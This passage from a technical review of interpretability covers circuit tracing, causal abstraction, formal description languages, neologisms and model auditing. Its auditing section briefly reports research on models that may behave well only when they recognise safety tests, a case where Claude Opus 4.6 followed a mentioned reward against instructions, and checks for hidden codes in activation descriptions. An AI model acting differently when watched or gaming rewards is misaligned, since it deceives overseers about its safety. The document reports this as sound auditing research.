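The parts therefore combine exactly as numbers, but the calculation doesn't use their labels, so shuffling the labels wouldn't change the graph. To turn a graph into a readable account, Ameisen and colleagues had to relabel features by hand and group those with similar roles. Grouping features requires judging that their differences don't matter for the prompt being studied. Researchers can test the resulting account with interventions, which *circuit-tracer* also supports.

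Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes the graphs as only partially revealing the model's steps. The error nodes have no explanation, and because the attention patterns are held fixed, the graphs don't explain why the heads attend where they do. A graph for one prompt also doesn't show whether the model would take the same steps on another. Still, the approach has spread quickly, and Neuronpedia presents replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations.

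### Starting from a program

In causal abstraction, a researcher starts with the whole circuit rather than its parts, writing a program that might describe it and then testing whether the network implements that program. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes this theory as a common language for mechanistic interpretability, partly to keep researchers from giving explanations that have nothing to do with a model's internals.

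Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate it with a task from psychology. Someone sees two pairs of objects and has to decide whether both pairs show the same relation, where the relation is either "same" or "different". A natural program has three steps:

```
B1 = (A1 == A2)
B2 = (A3 == A4)
C  = (B1 == B2)
```

The following network, adapted from theirs, receives four inputs that are each 0 or 1. Two neurons compute max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂) and max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁), whose sum *a* is 0 if the first pair matches and 1 if it doesn't. Two more neurons do the same for the second pair and give *b*. The output is

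*y* = max(0, |*a* − *b*| − 0.99(*a* + *b*)),

where *y* = 0 means "yes".

The researcher also needs a mapping from the network to the program. B1 corresponds to the first two neurons and is true if their values are equal. An interchange intervention then tests the network and the program together. For example, the base input could be 0, 0, 0, 1 and the source 1, 0, 0, 0. On the base input, *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, so *y* = 0.01 and the network outputs "no". Copying the first two neurons from the source changes *a* to 1, so *y* becomes 0 and the output becomes "yes". In the program, copying B1 from the source makes it false. B2 is also false, so the program's output changes from "no" to "yes" as well.

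The program is an abstraction of the network if the two agree for every base, every source and every choice of variables to copy. In practice, researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of tested interventions on which the two agree. This test covers the connections as well as the parts, because B1 must take the right value and the rest of the network must use that value as the program does.

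In trained networks, the variables of a program rarely correspond to separate groups of neurons. Geiger and colleagues report that an earlier search found no such groups for B1 and B2 in a network trained on this task. The program did fit after the researchers rotated the space of activations, so that each variable corresponded to a few directions instead of a few neurons. Distributed alignment search learns such a rotation by adjusting it until the interventions agree with the program. This extra step is mathematically valid because reversible changes of variables compose with other exact transformations, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains.

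### Any program can fit any network

A rotation is a simple mapping, but the definition of causal abstraction also permits far more complicated ones. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the test is then worthless. If a network and a program both solve a task, some mapping makes them agree on every interchange intervention, under four further assumptions:

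- The possible inputs form a list, even if it is infinite, as all finite texts do.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, some list of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the program's variables.

Roughly speaking, the activations identify the input, so a complicated enough mapping can act as a lookup table. It can compute the program's variables itself and select activations that make the network output the program's answer. The program then describes the mapping's computation rather than the network's.

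Sutter and colleagues also showed that researchers can find such mappings in practice. In one task, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to name Juana. The program checks the order in which the names occur and picks the other person. Using a neural network as the mapping, the researchers got perfect agreement between this program and Pythia models with random weights. These models cannot do the task, so the problem occurs even when the theorem's assumption that the network solves the task is false. The largest model they tested began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but their most complex mapping fitted almost perfectly throughout training. Linear mappings followed the model's performance more closely.

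One reply is to allow only linear mappings. This assumes that models store the relevant concepts as directions, but Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some concepts aren't stored that way.

Geiger and colleagues instead accept that even a contrived mapping shows implementation in a minimal sense, because it lets a researcher control the network exactly as the program predicts. But they deny that every implementation is a good explanation, since we usually want explanations to predict behaviour in new situations. If a child compares shapes and faces using the program above, the same program should work for arrows, but a lookup table has no entry for them.

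Experiments by Sutter and colleagues support this reply. When they tested a mapping on names that were not in its training data, agreement was low. Researchers should therefore report results on new kinds of input as well as on new examples of the same kind.

### Linear mappings can mislead too

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports false matches that need only linear mappings and also work on held-out prompts. A feature has an input side, which determines its value, and an output side, which determines its effect. A mapping can take the two sides from unrelated parts of a model.

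The main example is two-digit addition in Llama 3.1 8B. The hypothetical program adds the ones digits, records whether to carry a one, and adds the carry to the tens. If a researcher runs the model on 27 + 64, which has a carry, and replaces the carry variable with the one from 18 + 11, which has no carry, the answer should drop from 91 to 81.

A simplified version of the geometry shows how this can happen without a real carry variable. Suppose direction *u* has the value 1 for sums with a carry and −1 for sums without, while adding 1 to direction *s* adds 1 to the model's answer. The model need not connect the two. A researcher can still describe the same activations with the coordinates

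*p* = *u*,  *q* = *s* − 5*u*.

This change is linear and reversible, because *s* = *q* + 5*p*. Copying *p* from the source while keeping *q* from the base gives

*s*(new) = *s*(base) + 5(*u*(source) − *u*(base)).

*s* falls by 10 if only the base has a carry, rises by 10 if only the source has one, and otherwise stays the same. These changes agree with the program, but the connection between *u* and *s* comes from the coordinates. With 7 in place of 5, the supposed carry would change the answer by 14. Sutter and colleagues found mappings that used the carry to shift the answer by numbers other than 10.

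They then removed the two-dimensional space that their mapping used. Accuracy on addition fell from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while removing random two-dimensional spaces left it at 99.1 per cent. The model therefore seems not to need this space for addition, though models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

The same method produced an obviously false result in Pythia 1B. Copying in the gender of "woman" made the model favour "are" over "is", as if English verbs became plural after feminine nouns. In a comparison with real subject-verb agreement, the direction that separated singular from plural subjects also controlled the verb, and unmodified prompts already lay in the region for the right output. In the two false cases, the direction that separated the prompts was at right angles to the one that changed the output. Agreement under interchange interventions is therefore necessary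 for a good account but not sufficient, and a removal test and a plot of this kind are worth adding.

### Two routes to the same explanation

Causal abstraction needs a candidate program to test, and researchers often don't have a good one. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) instead starts by dividing the network into parts that are easier to explain. Its framework uses category theory, a branch of mathematics about how processes combine. It builds on *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (Tull, Lorenz and colleagues, 2024), which treats a model as a wiring diagram plus a function for each box in the diagram.

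A researcher can reach an explanation of a part by two routes. The first goes directly from the part's place in the diagram to a label. The second goes from the part to the function it computes, and from that function to a label. Gauderis and colleagues require the results to agree:

*I*_S(*f*) = *I*_C(⟦*f*⟧),

where *f* is a part, ⟦*f*⟧ the function it computes, *I*_S the first way of assigning labels and *I*_C the second.

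The same must hold for parts in combination. In the circuit that computes the fraction of x's, combining the explanations of the block and the head in the way the diagram connects those parts must give the same result as explaining the whole circuit from its behaviour. Two parts that compute the same function therefore cannot have different labels.

The label "a mathematical function" would pass this test for every part. Gauderis and colleagues therefore add that someone must be able to reconstruct each part's function from its explanation, to within a tolerance ε:

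*d*(⟦*f*⟧, *R*(*I*_S(*f*))) ≤ ε for every part *f*.

Here *R* is the reconstruction and *d* measures how much two functions differ, for example on ordinary text or under interventions.

If every reconstruction is exact, so is the combined account. But a small error in each part doesn't guarantee a small error overall. Suppose every part can double any error it receives and adds an error of up to ε of its own. After five parts, the error can reach

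(1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16)ε = 31ε.

If every part halves the errors it receives, the total stays below 2ε. The tolerance for each part should therefore depend on how much later parts shrink or amplify its errors.

### Choosing between decompositions

Many ways of dividing a network can satisfy these conditions, so Gauderis and colleagues prefer the one with the shortest description. They count the bits needed to describe the wiring diagram and each part's function, then add the bits needed to translate the functions into human terms. They prove that the shortest description of the explanation is no longer than this total.

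Under their parsimony criterion, a new decomposition of a model is at least as good as the old one if it lowers the representation cost by at least as much as it raises the interpretation cost. For example, suppose splitting a large part into simpler ones lowers the representation cost from 1,000 bits to 700. The split is worthwhile if the interpretation cost rises by 150 bits, but not if it rises by 400.

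Both results follow fairly directly from the definitions. The interpretation cost is the harder problem. It depends on what a person already understands, and nobody has a general way to measure it. The human concepts also come from outside the theory. Tull and colleagues define an interpretation as a partial mapping to "human-friendly" terms and note that components such as attention heads typically start without one.

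Gauderis and colleagues therefore minimise the representation cost and hope that simpler parts are also easier to understand. They base this hope on a conjecture called the weak principle of explanatory optimism, which holds, roughly, that people can understand most of the important behaviour of an intelligent system. Their theorems don't depend on the conjecture, but the guarantee that compression improves an explanation holds only if the measure of simplicity ranks models in the same order as ease of interpretation, which is in doubt. The paper leaves describing the parts and validating the descriptions to future work.

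### Circuits with known answers

Researchers can judge an account more reliably if they know what the circuit does. RASP is a small programming language whose operations match what attention heads and feed-forward blocks can compute. In slightly simplified form, the program for the fraction of x's is:

```
is_x   = (tokens == "x")
so_far = select(indices, indices, <=)
output = aggregate(so_far, is_x)
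```

The first line becomes the feed-forward block, and the other two become the attention head. A compiler called Tracr translates such programs into transformer weights, so every part has a known purpose. These weights don't look like those of trained models, so the benchmark InterpBench retrains the models until their weights look more natural. During retraining, interchange interventions keep each part in its original role, and a penalty keeps other parts from contributing.

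Transformer Programs, which Friedman, Wettig and Chen introduced in 2023, reach a similar result without starting from a program. They are transformers trained under constraints that let software convert the finished model into readable code. Recovering a program from an ordinary trained network is much harder. Barez and colleagues point out that researchers were already doing a version of this in the 1990s, when they extracted finite-state automata (simple machines with a fixed set of states) from recurrent networks.

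Khan and colleagues used 84 circuits from InterpBench to test whether language models can explain a circuit once someone has located it. They annotated each of the 163 components with a short description and one of five roles, such as "indicator" for the block above and "aggregator" for the head. Their system, HYVE, examines one component at a time. It observes the component's activity, proposes a hypothesis, and tests the hypothesis by writing and running code for an intervention. If the test refutes the hypothesis, the system tries again. Finally, it describes the task that the whole circuit performs.

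| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3 Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct roles | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Quality of component descriptions | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct task descriptions | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| Code that ran without error | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.62 |

The role scores are less impressive than they look, because 72 of the 163 components are "mappers" and a system that always answered "mapper" would score 0.44. The descriptions are a harder test. Two judge models rated each description as wrong, partly right or right, and the lower rating counted.

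For the three stronger models, the task descriptions scored well above the component descriptions. But HYVE also receives examples of the circuit's inputs and outputs, and it may identify a task such as sorting from those alone. The higher scores therefore don't show that imperfect explanations of parts combine into a good account of the whole.

The models were weakest at validation. The stronger ones usually proposed hypotheses that fitted their observations, but then planned incomplete tests, wrote code that failed, or never settled the question. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests, but only about half of its code ran. Newer models may well do better.

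The circuits are also small, with two components on average and ten at most. Khan and colleagues also applied HYVE to a naturally trained model, Llama 3 8B, on a ten-component circuit that adds three numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained eight components correctly, while GPT-5.4 gave correct explanations for six and partly correct ones for three. Other researchers had already published an analysis of this circuit, so the two explainer models may have reproduced some answers from their training data.

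### Verifying one block at a time

A guarantee for a whole model could also come from combining guarantees for its parts. Ladner and Althoff, who proved bounds on how closely a stand-in network matches a single layer, propose doing this one block at a time, where each block consists of an attention layer and a feed-forward network. For each block, a verifier would bound the stand-in's error across a box of inputs, as before, and compute a set containing every possible output of the block.

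The results can be combined if each block's output set lies inside the next block's input box. This again restricts what one part can pass to the next, but in terms of ranges of numbers instead of concepts. If the first block can produce values from −2 to 2 and the proof for the second covers only inputs from −0.4 to 0.4, the two proofs can't be combined.

Ladner and Althoff report that the boxes they used are still too small to contain the previous block's output set, for instance by a factor of five at layer 6 of GPT-2. They suggest using more computation to tighten the output sets, enlarging the next block's box, or retraining parts of the model to be more robust. Tightening one block's output set also helps the blocks after it, but enlarging a block's box may enlarge its output set too, so that it no longer fits the next box.

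## What can English express that formal languages cannot?

An explanation of a circuit can be no better than the descriptions of its units, and some units are hard to describe in a fixed notation. A formal description can leave out detail or how strongly a unit fires, or turn a mixture of meanings into an unreadable list, and the notation may have no term for the concept. English sentences can in principle avoid most of these problems, although the labels that language models write often don't.

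### Detail

The semantic regex `[:field musician:]` is too broad because it covers "guitarist", while its feature fires on the names of famous musicians. Boggust and colleagues trace such errors to their preference for short descriptions. They prompt the model to use as few components as possible and to output the simplest pattern that fits. The grammar would also allow `[:field names of famous musicians:]`, since any phrase can fill the slot. The instructions therefore probably caused the loss of precision.

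In another example from the same prompt, a feature fires on "the" in phrases like "three times the rate seen in Hawaii". The English explanation is that "the" activates the feature when it stands between a multiplier and an amount. The pattern `[:field number:][:symbol times the:][:field amount:]` matches the right phrases, but the language cannot mark "the" as the active word. This matters for a circuit because a later attention head has to read the feature at a particular position.

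### Degree

Mu and Andreas's formulas describe only the top 0.5 per cent of a neuron's activations; Mu and Andreas treated the rest as "off". La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco extended the method to lower activations in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023). They used a clustering algorithm to sort each neuron's non-zero activations into five ranges, then searched for the best three-concept formula for each range. A faster search made this practical by cutting the time per formula from about an hour to under two minutes.

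The table shows their results for the last layer of ResNet-18.

| Activation range | Mean IoU | Unspecialised |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.27 | 93% |
| Second | 0.15 | 37% |
| Third | 0.12 | 1% |
| Fourth | 0.10 | 0% |
| Highest | 0.09 | 0% |

"Unspecialised" means the best formula was generic, such as "black OR blue OR grey". Untrained networks produced such formulas in every range, so the formulas probably don't reflect anything the neuron has learned. The lowest range probably has the best IoU just because its activations and these colours both cover large parts of most images.

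Formulas tend to become more specific as the activation rises above the unspecialised ranges. One neuron responds to streets in increasingly specific settings. Another neuron's formulas describe windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges. In preliminary experiments, La Rosa and colleagues found that networks use several ranges to make decisions, so a description of the top range alone is incomplete.

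They also inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged that about 85 per cent respond to unrelated concepts somewhere in their full range. For the top range alone, Mu and Andreas had found 31 per cent. This doesn't show that lower activations are more mixed, because five formulas give a neuron five chances to include something unrelated. If each range had an independent 31 per cent chance, the total would be

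1 − 0.69⁵ ≈ 0.84.

Language models show a similar pattern. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) found that, in the Llama neurons most relevant to the concepts it tested, different concepts tended to produce activations of different strengths. The activation ranges overlapped more in less relevant neurons, and completely in one GPT-2 neuron. Moderate activations can also be useful to an auditor. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) found that images that moderately activate a classifier's output neuron can include mislabelled ones and exceptions to a spurious pattern the classifier has learned.

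Both English and formal languages can express degree. English does so with phrases like "weakly for buildings, strongly for streets". In fuzzy logic, the truth value of a formula can be any number from 0 to 1. *Neural networks as fuzzy logic formulas* (Heiman, Kuusisto and Turunen, 2026) studies a fuzzy logic with a constant for every fraction in this range. The constants let a researcher state a minimum strength. For example, the formula 0.8 → *p* is fully true exactly when *p* has a value of at least 0.8.

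This logic provably has the same expressive power as feed-forward networks with rational weights and neurons that compute max(0, *x*), once the activations are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A formula can therefore preserve every degree of activation. But a formula that reproduces a whole network restates its arithmetic and may be no easier to understand than the weights.

### Mixture

A semantic regex can describe a feature with two unrelated meanings, as in `[:field clothing:]|[:field Ernest:]`. When a feature mixes many more, the pattern becomes incoherent. Boggust and colleagues give this example, where the dots stand for further alternatives:

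```
@{:context syntax:}([:symbol by:]|[:symbol (:]|[:symbol last:]|[:symbol then:]|...|[:symbol ->:])
```

Like the odd formulas for image neurons, this list may stand for a single concept that nobody has recognised. An English label such as "miscellaneous syntax" could be much shorter, but it would hide that possibility. With the long list, readers can at least see that a concept may be missing, and a program can search for similar lists. For mixtures, then, the advantage of English is mostly brevity.

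Describing each activation range separately can untangle some mixtures, such as the neuron for windmills and closets. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) instead proposes describing combinations of features. If *N*ᵢ is the set of inputs that activate feature *i*, a set *M* of features picks out the inputs that activate all of them:

θ_M = ⋂ *N*ᵢ, over all *i* in *M*.

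Suppose one feature fires on either clothing or the name Ernest, and another fires on either clothing or weather. An input that activates both is probably about clothing. Any language with "and" can express this combination exactly, but researchers would first have to find the useful combinations among a vast number of possible ones.

### Concepts without a word

A model may also use concepts that people have no word for. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) starts from the premise that people and machines have different concepts. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo surprised top players with its 37th move in a game against Lee Sedol, and nobody has yet identified the general idea behind it. People can learn some of these concepts, however. Other researchers extracted concepts from the chess program AlphaZero that were new to human players, and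 taught them to four grandmasters who had all won world titles.

Hewitt and colleagues propose inventing words for these concepts. A new word is short enough to reuse and combines with ordinary language. It can also keep people from assuming they already understand the concept, as they might with a familiar word. OpenAI researchers found a "sentiment neuron", for example, and that name can lead people to assume the neuron tracks what they themselves mean by sentiment.

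To create such a word, the researchers add a token to a model's vocabulary and train only the list of numbers that represents it. Each training example has a request that contains the new word, one response that shows the concept, and one that doesn't.

Two of the three experiments each taught Gemma, a Google model, a human concept. One of them taught it a new word for "diverse". When Gemma guesses a number from 1 to 9, it normally picks 5 or 7 so often that it has only about a 20 per cent chance of finding the right number in 100 guesses. The new word made its guesses much more varied.

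The remaining experiment is closer to explaining a model. The researchers trained a new word on the answers that Gemma itself had rated highest. When they put "extremely" before the word in a request, Gemma rated the answers 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not". The difference is modest, but the training data contained no requests with "not", so the new word combined with ordinary English.

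### Does English have the same gap?

Hewitt and colleagues accept that English may already have enough words to describe any concept, if necessary in a paragraph, but they argue that long descriptions are impractical. It would be like having to define "house" every time you mention one.

A later study, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025), tested how much a paragraph can convey. The researchers trained new words for seven traits of answers and asked Gemma 3 4B what each word meant. Another model condensed Gemma's replies into an English description. The researchers then replaced the new word with either this description or a synonym that Gemma had suggested. The table shows how far each replacement moved Gemma's answers from their usual style (0%) to that of the training examples (100%).

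| Trait | New word | English description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answer | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The English descriptions did nearly as well as the new words on average, while single synonyms did much worse. This fits the view that English mainly lacks short names for these concepts. But people already have words for all seven traits, so the test shows little about unfamiliar concepts.

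A better test uses a new word for answers that a stronger model, Gemini, rates as more probable than a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67 per cent of the time when given the word, and 28 per cent when given five examples instead. The paper doesn't compare the word with an English description of the concept.

The study also found that models can give English words meanings that people don't share. Gemma suggested "lack" as a synonym for the word that produces one-sentence answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut the average length of its answers from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's median from 37 sentences to 4, although that model had no part in the training. A judge model might therefore score an English label highly because of a meaning that no human reader would see in it.

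A formal language can also add a term for an unnamed concept, such as C17 for "whatever activates feature 17". This definition is exact but doesn't explain the concept. Learned words have a similar weakness, because they stand for a pattern in a model's responses and people can use them without knowing which units produce it. Later papers have mostly used them to control models. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) uses them for steering, and *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) ties bad behaviour to a new word during training and removes the word before deployment.

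### Questions about every possible input

Formal languages have a clear advantage for claims about all inputs, such as "an applicant's marital status never changes the decision". English can state this claim, but a formal version also specifies exactly what a program must check.

Arenas, Baez and colleagues (2021), in *Foundations of Symbolic Languages for Model Interpretability*, designed a logic called FOIL for such claims. It covers models that turn yes-or-no inputs into a yes-or-no decision. Their example is a loan model with seven inputs, including whether the applicant has children and is married. A partial description of an applicant leaves some inputs open, written ⊥. FOIL adds two basic terms to ordinary first-order logic:

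- Pos(*x*) means that *x* is a complete description and the model accepts it.
- *x* ⊆ *y* means that *y* agrees with *x* on every input that *x* specifies.

To find out whether the model would ever accept a married applicant without children, a researcher can write

∃*x* (Pos(*x*) ∧ (⊥, ⊥, ⊥, ⊥, 0, 1, ⊥) ⊆ *x*).

A sufficient reason for an acceptance is a partial description *y* of the applicant such that the model accepts everyone who fits it:

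∀*z* ((*y* ⊆ *z* ∧ Full(*z*)) → Pos(*z*)).

Here Full(*z*), which FOIL can define, means that *z* gives every input a value. FOIL can also define a biased decision as one that would change if protected inputs, such as marital status, were different and all other inputs stayed the same.

With seven inputs, a program can try all 128 possible applicants. With 350 inputs there are about 10¹⁰⁵, too many to try, so the program has to reason from the model's structure. Arenas and colleagues proved that this can be hard even for decision trees, which many people consider easy to interpret. For example, it is NP-hard to determine whether a partial description fits at least one accepted applicant who would still be accepted whichever single input changed. Queries that use only "there is" or only "for all" are much easier. On decision trees with up to 350 inputs and 1,000 leaves, each of the 60 test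 queries took at most 2.5 seconds.

FOIL also cannot express some common questions. It can define a sufficient reason from which no input can be dropped, but not a sufficient reason with the fewest inputs. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026) proved this limit in *ExplAIner* and designed a language that overcomes it. The language, ExplAIner, adds a way to compare how many inputs two descriptions specify, and restricts how "there is" and "for all" can be combined. A program can answer any fixed ExplAIner query with a fixed number of calls to a SAT solver, which tests whether a formula of propositional logic can be true.

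This guarantee requires a quick way to check whether a model accepts everyone who fits a partial description. Decision trees allow this, but for neural networks the check is a type of NP-hard verification problem.

### Questions about neurons and weights

FOIL treats a model as a black box. Grohe, Standke and colleagues (2024), in *Query languages for neural networks*, compared a black-box language for networks with real-valued inputs to a white-box language that can refer to neurons and weights. In the black-box language, *F* stands for the function that the network computes. If the bank rejects application *a* and accepts any score above 0.9, the closest successful application *x* satisfies

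*F*(*x*) > 0.9 ∧ ∀*y* (*F*(*y*) > 0.9 → *d*(*x*, *a*) ≤ *d*(*y*, *a*)),

where *d* measures distance.

The white-box language resembles SQL, the standard language for databases. It treats the network as a table of neurons and connections and can add up weights. A researcher can use it to list the hidden neurons that contribute little to the output for a given input, which the black-box language cannot express. But the white-box language has no loops, so a researcher must know the number of layers even to write a query that computes the network's output. *Recursive querying of neural networks via weighted structures* (2026) adds recursion to the language.

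If a network's depth is known and its neurons compute max(0, *x*), the white-box language can express every query from the linear version of the black-box language. Grohe and colleagues summarise this as "SQL can verify neural networks." For a fixed query, the time to answer it grows only polynomially with the network's size. This doesn't contradict the NP-hardness of verification, because a fixed query has a fixed number of variables. A claim about all inputs needs a variable for every input number, so a claim about one layer of GPT-2 Small would need 768 variables for each token. For the black-box language, the computation required grows exponentially with the number of variables.

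These query languages, like the existing proofs about networks, are exact only because they avoid terms such as "clock time". An auditor could use a white-box query to find the neurons that contribute most to an output, but would need another way to describe what those neurons respond to.

### Extending the language

Boggust and colleagues suggest adding more specific terms to semantic regexes, such as `[:field musician.name:]`, and a flag for ignoring capital letters. The flag would help because the model that writes the patterns sometimes writes `[:symbol fruit:]` and sometimes lists "fruit" and "Fruit" separately, so readers can infer little from a missing "Fruit". A program could apply the flag without a judge model, but the judge would still have to decide who counts as a musician for `musician.name`.

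A term for strength would make the description testable by replacement, and a marker for the active token would let a program check the position. But each addition could make descriptions harder to compare, as in description logics. ExplAIner suggests that designers can limit this difficulty by restricting how the new terms combine.

### Mixing English with formal patterns

Semantic regexes already contain English in their fields and contexts. This lets them express much of what English can, but makes them harder to check. For example, `[:field human rights legislation:]` gives a program no exact string to search for, so the pattern is just an English label in brackets.

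Researchers could make such phrases more useful by storing the judge's decisions, such as whether "noon" counts as a time, and reusing them in every description. Then, even if a decision were wrong, the term would mean the same thing throughout an account of a circuit.

Another option is to show readers an English explanation alongside each formal pattern. Boggust and colleagues already have the model write a short explanation before each pattern, because this helps it follow the syntax. In the "three times the rate" example, the explanation identifies the active word, which the pattern leaves out. Readers would then see this detail, and a program could still check the pattern.

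But those checks would not cover the English part, and readers would probably rely on it because it is easier to read. A program could generate the English from the pattern, as the parser for Attempto Controlled English does with its paraphrases. The two would then always agree, but the English could not restore anything the pattern had lost. It would be more informative to write them separately, test both on the same passages, and look at the feature's real activations wherever they disagree, since one of them must be wrong there.

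## Do formal explanations help people audit a model?

An auditor checks whether a model is safe to use, or whether its developer's claims about it are true. Descriptions of features help only if the auditor can find the relevant ones, read them correctly and show other people why to believe them. Often there is no precise claim to check. Cotra (2026) complains in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies don't make structured claims about risk that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. A formal language might help companies make such claims, at least about a model's internals.

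### Four jobs for a description

Suppose an auditor suspects that a model behaves well in safety tests only because it recognises them. The auditor has to look for signs of this, compare the model with its next version, trace each claim to the test that supports it, and repeat that test.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked through machine-written English descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations for signs that the model recognised it was being tested. A search for the word "evaluation" would return both "this is a safety evaluation context", which is such a sign, and "careful evaluation of multiple sources", which isn't. They needed a language model to tell such cases apart, and it agreed with the researchers' own judgement on 97 per cent of 186 descriptions. An ontology could give the two meanings separate classes. A query for tests would then also return narrower classes, such as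 coding benchmarks, even if their names don't include the word "test". But someone would still have to put each description in the right class, which takes the same judgement.

Comparing two versions of a model is harder, because a newly trained autoencoder numbers its features differently and may find different ones. Matching features by the wording of their descriptions would report many false changes, because semantic regexes for the same feature often differ. A reasoner could recognise some differently worded definitions as equivalent. It is probably safer to keep the old description and test it on the new version with the same passages. If the description is a program, any change in the score comes from the audited model, but with an English label it may also come from the judge model.

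A claim about a feature is traceable only if there is a record of the model version, the passages, the threshold for counting the feature as active, and the judge. An English label can have such a record too, but a program also determines which passages should activate the feature, so another auditor can rerun the comparison without the original judge.

Some results are hard to reproduce, whatever language the explanation is written in. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, with instructions that mentioned a reward for even numbers. It almost always gave an even number. However, this result depended on small details of the prompt and the numerical computation, and they could not reproduce it through the public interface. Features can also change when an input is paraphrased, so an auditor should repeat a test on both the original inputs and reworded ones.

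### Patterns and English in a user study

Boggust and colleagues tested how well people understand semantic regexes. They recruited 24 AI experts from one organisation and chose 12 features of GPT-2 Small. Each participant saw three English descriptions and three regexes, all for different features, so about six people saw each description. For each description, the participant wrote three phrases that should activate the feature and one near miss, which almost fits the description but should not activate the feature.

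The score was the strongest activation among the three phrases minus the activation of the near miss. A high score suggests that the participant could tell what activates the feature from what doesn't. Average scores were at least as high with the regex as with English on 9 of the 12 features.

The English descriptions often misled people by adding detail. One feature fires on forms of "expected to", and its English description adds that the phrase often indicates anticipation or prediction. One participant therefore offered "He does not know meaning of the phrase expected to" as a near miss, but it activated the feature strongly. The regex, `[:lexeme expect:][:symbol to:]`, gives no reason to think anticipation matters.

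English explanations did clearly better than regexes on two features, including the one for days of the week, where people given the regex wrote single words instead of sentences. Boggust and colleagues considered both regexes accurate but too brief to lead people to write phrases that activate the feature strongly. Showing an example sentence next to the regex might solve this.

Nine out of twelve is weak evidence. If the two kinds of description were equally good and never tied, regexes would come out ahead on nine or more features by chance about 7 per cent of the time. The nine also include any features on which the two kinds tied. The score doesn't measure how near a near miss is, so an unrelated phrase that leaves the feature inactive would score just as well.

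The choice of features is a bigger limitation for auditing. The researchers kept only features whose two descriptions both scored above 75 per cent on detection, then checked by hand that the descriptions were accurate. The study therefore shows how well people understand correct descriptions, but not whether they would notice an incorrect one, which is a large part of an auditor's job.

### How well people read logic

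Older studies of ontologies and formal specifications have mixed results. *The Understandability of OWL Statements in Controlled English* (Kuhn, 2013) compared Attempto Controlled English with a simplified form of a common ontology notation. The 64 participants, who had no background in computer science or logic, looked at diagrams of small invented worlds and judged whether statements about them were true. They judged about 91 per cent of statements correctly in controlled English and 86 per cent in the notation, and they were faster with controlled English.

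In *Using Ontologies to Enhance Human Understandability of Global Post-hoc Explanations...*, Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues (2021) approximated neural networks with decision trees, using an ontology to favour more general concepts when building the trees. These trees matched the networks almost as closely as ordinary ones did, and people understood them significantly better in a study with four tasks. The participants read only the trees, so the study is evidence that an ontology can help choose good terms for an explanation, but it did not test whether people can read the ontology's axioms.

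Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) got a much worse result in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic (for System Validation)*. They asked 62 people, some of them familiar with formal methods, to judge whether sets of rules would keep an agent safe and let it complete its task in a simple game of capture the flag. The participants were right only 45 per cent of the time on average, and did about equally badly whether they saw the rules as logical formulas, text or a decision tree.

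Differences between the tasks probably explain most of this conflict. Kuhn's participants compared one statement at a time with a picture that showed everything relevant. In the capture-the-flag study, people had to work out what several rules jointly allow in every possible game, and translating the rules into words didn't make that easier. Describing one feature is more like Kuhn's task, while judging what a circuit of ten features can do is more like the capture-the-flag task. So for circuits, it would be better to have a program derive the consequences and show people specific cases to judge.

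The studies also made different comparisons, which may explain why their results seem to conflict on whether words or symbols are better. In Kuhn's study, English-like statements did better than another language whose meanings were also exact. In the study of features by Boggust and colleagues, symbolic patterns did better than loosely worded labels written by a language model. Controlled English might combine the advantages of words and symbols, but none of these studies tried it on features.

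### Reading activations in free English

The tools that auditors have recently adopted explain models in longer, freer English rather than in a formal language. A natural language autoencoder turns a list of activations into text and then rebuilds the list from that text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train it in three steps.

1. They make two copies of the model under study. One becomes the describer, and the other, cut off at the layer of interest, becomes the reconstructor.
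2. Another model summarises many short texts, concentrating on what matters for predicting the next word. The describer learns to produce each summary from the activations at the end of the text, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. This already accounts for 30 to 40 per cent of the variance in the activations.
3. Reinforcement learning then rewards the describer for texts that let the reconstructor rebuild the activations accurately. If *h* is the original list, *z* the text and *R* the reconstructor, training minimises the average of ‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖².

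This formula doesn't require *z* to be readable, but the describer starts from the readable style of the summaries, and a penalty discourages it from drifting too far. The researchers also looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the texts, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so the information seems to be mostly in the ordinary meaning of the words.

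### What the descriptions found in audits

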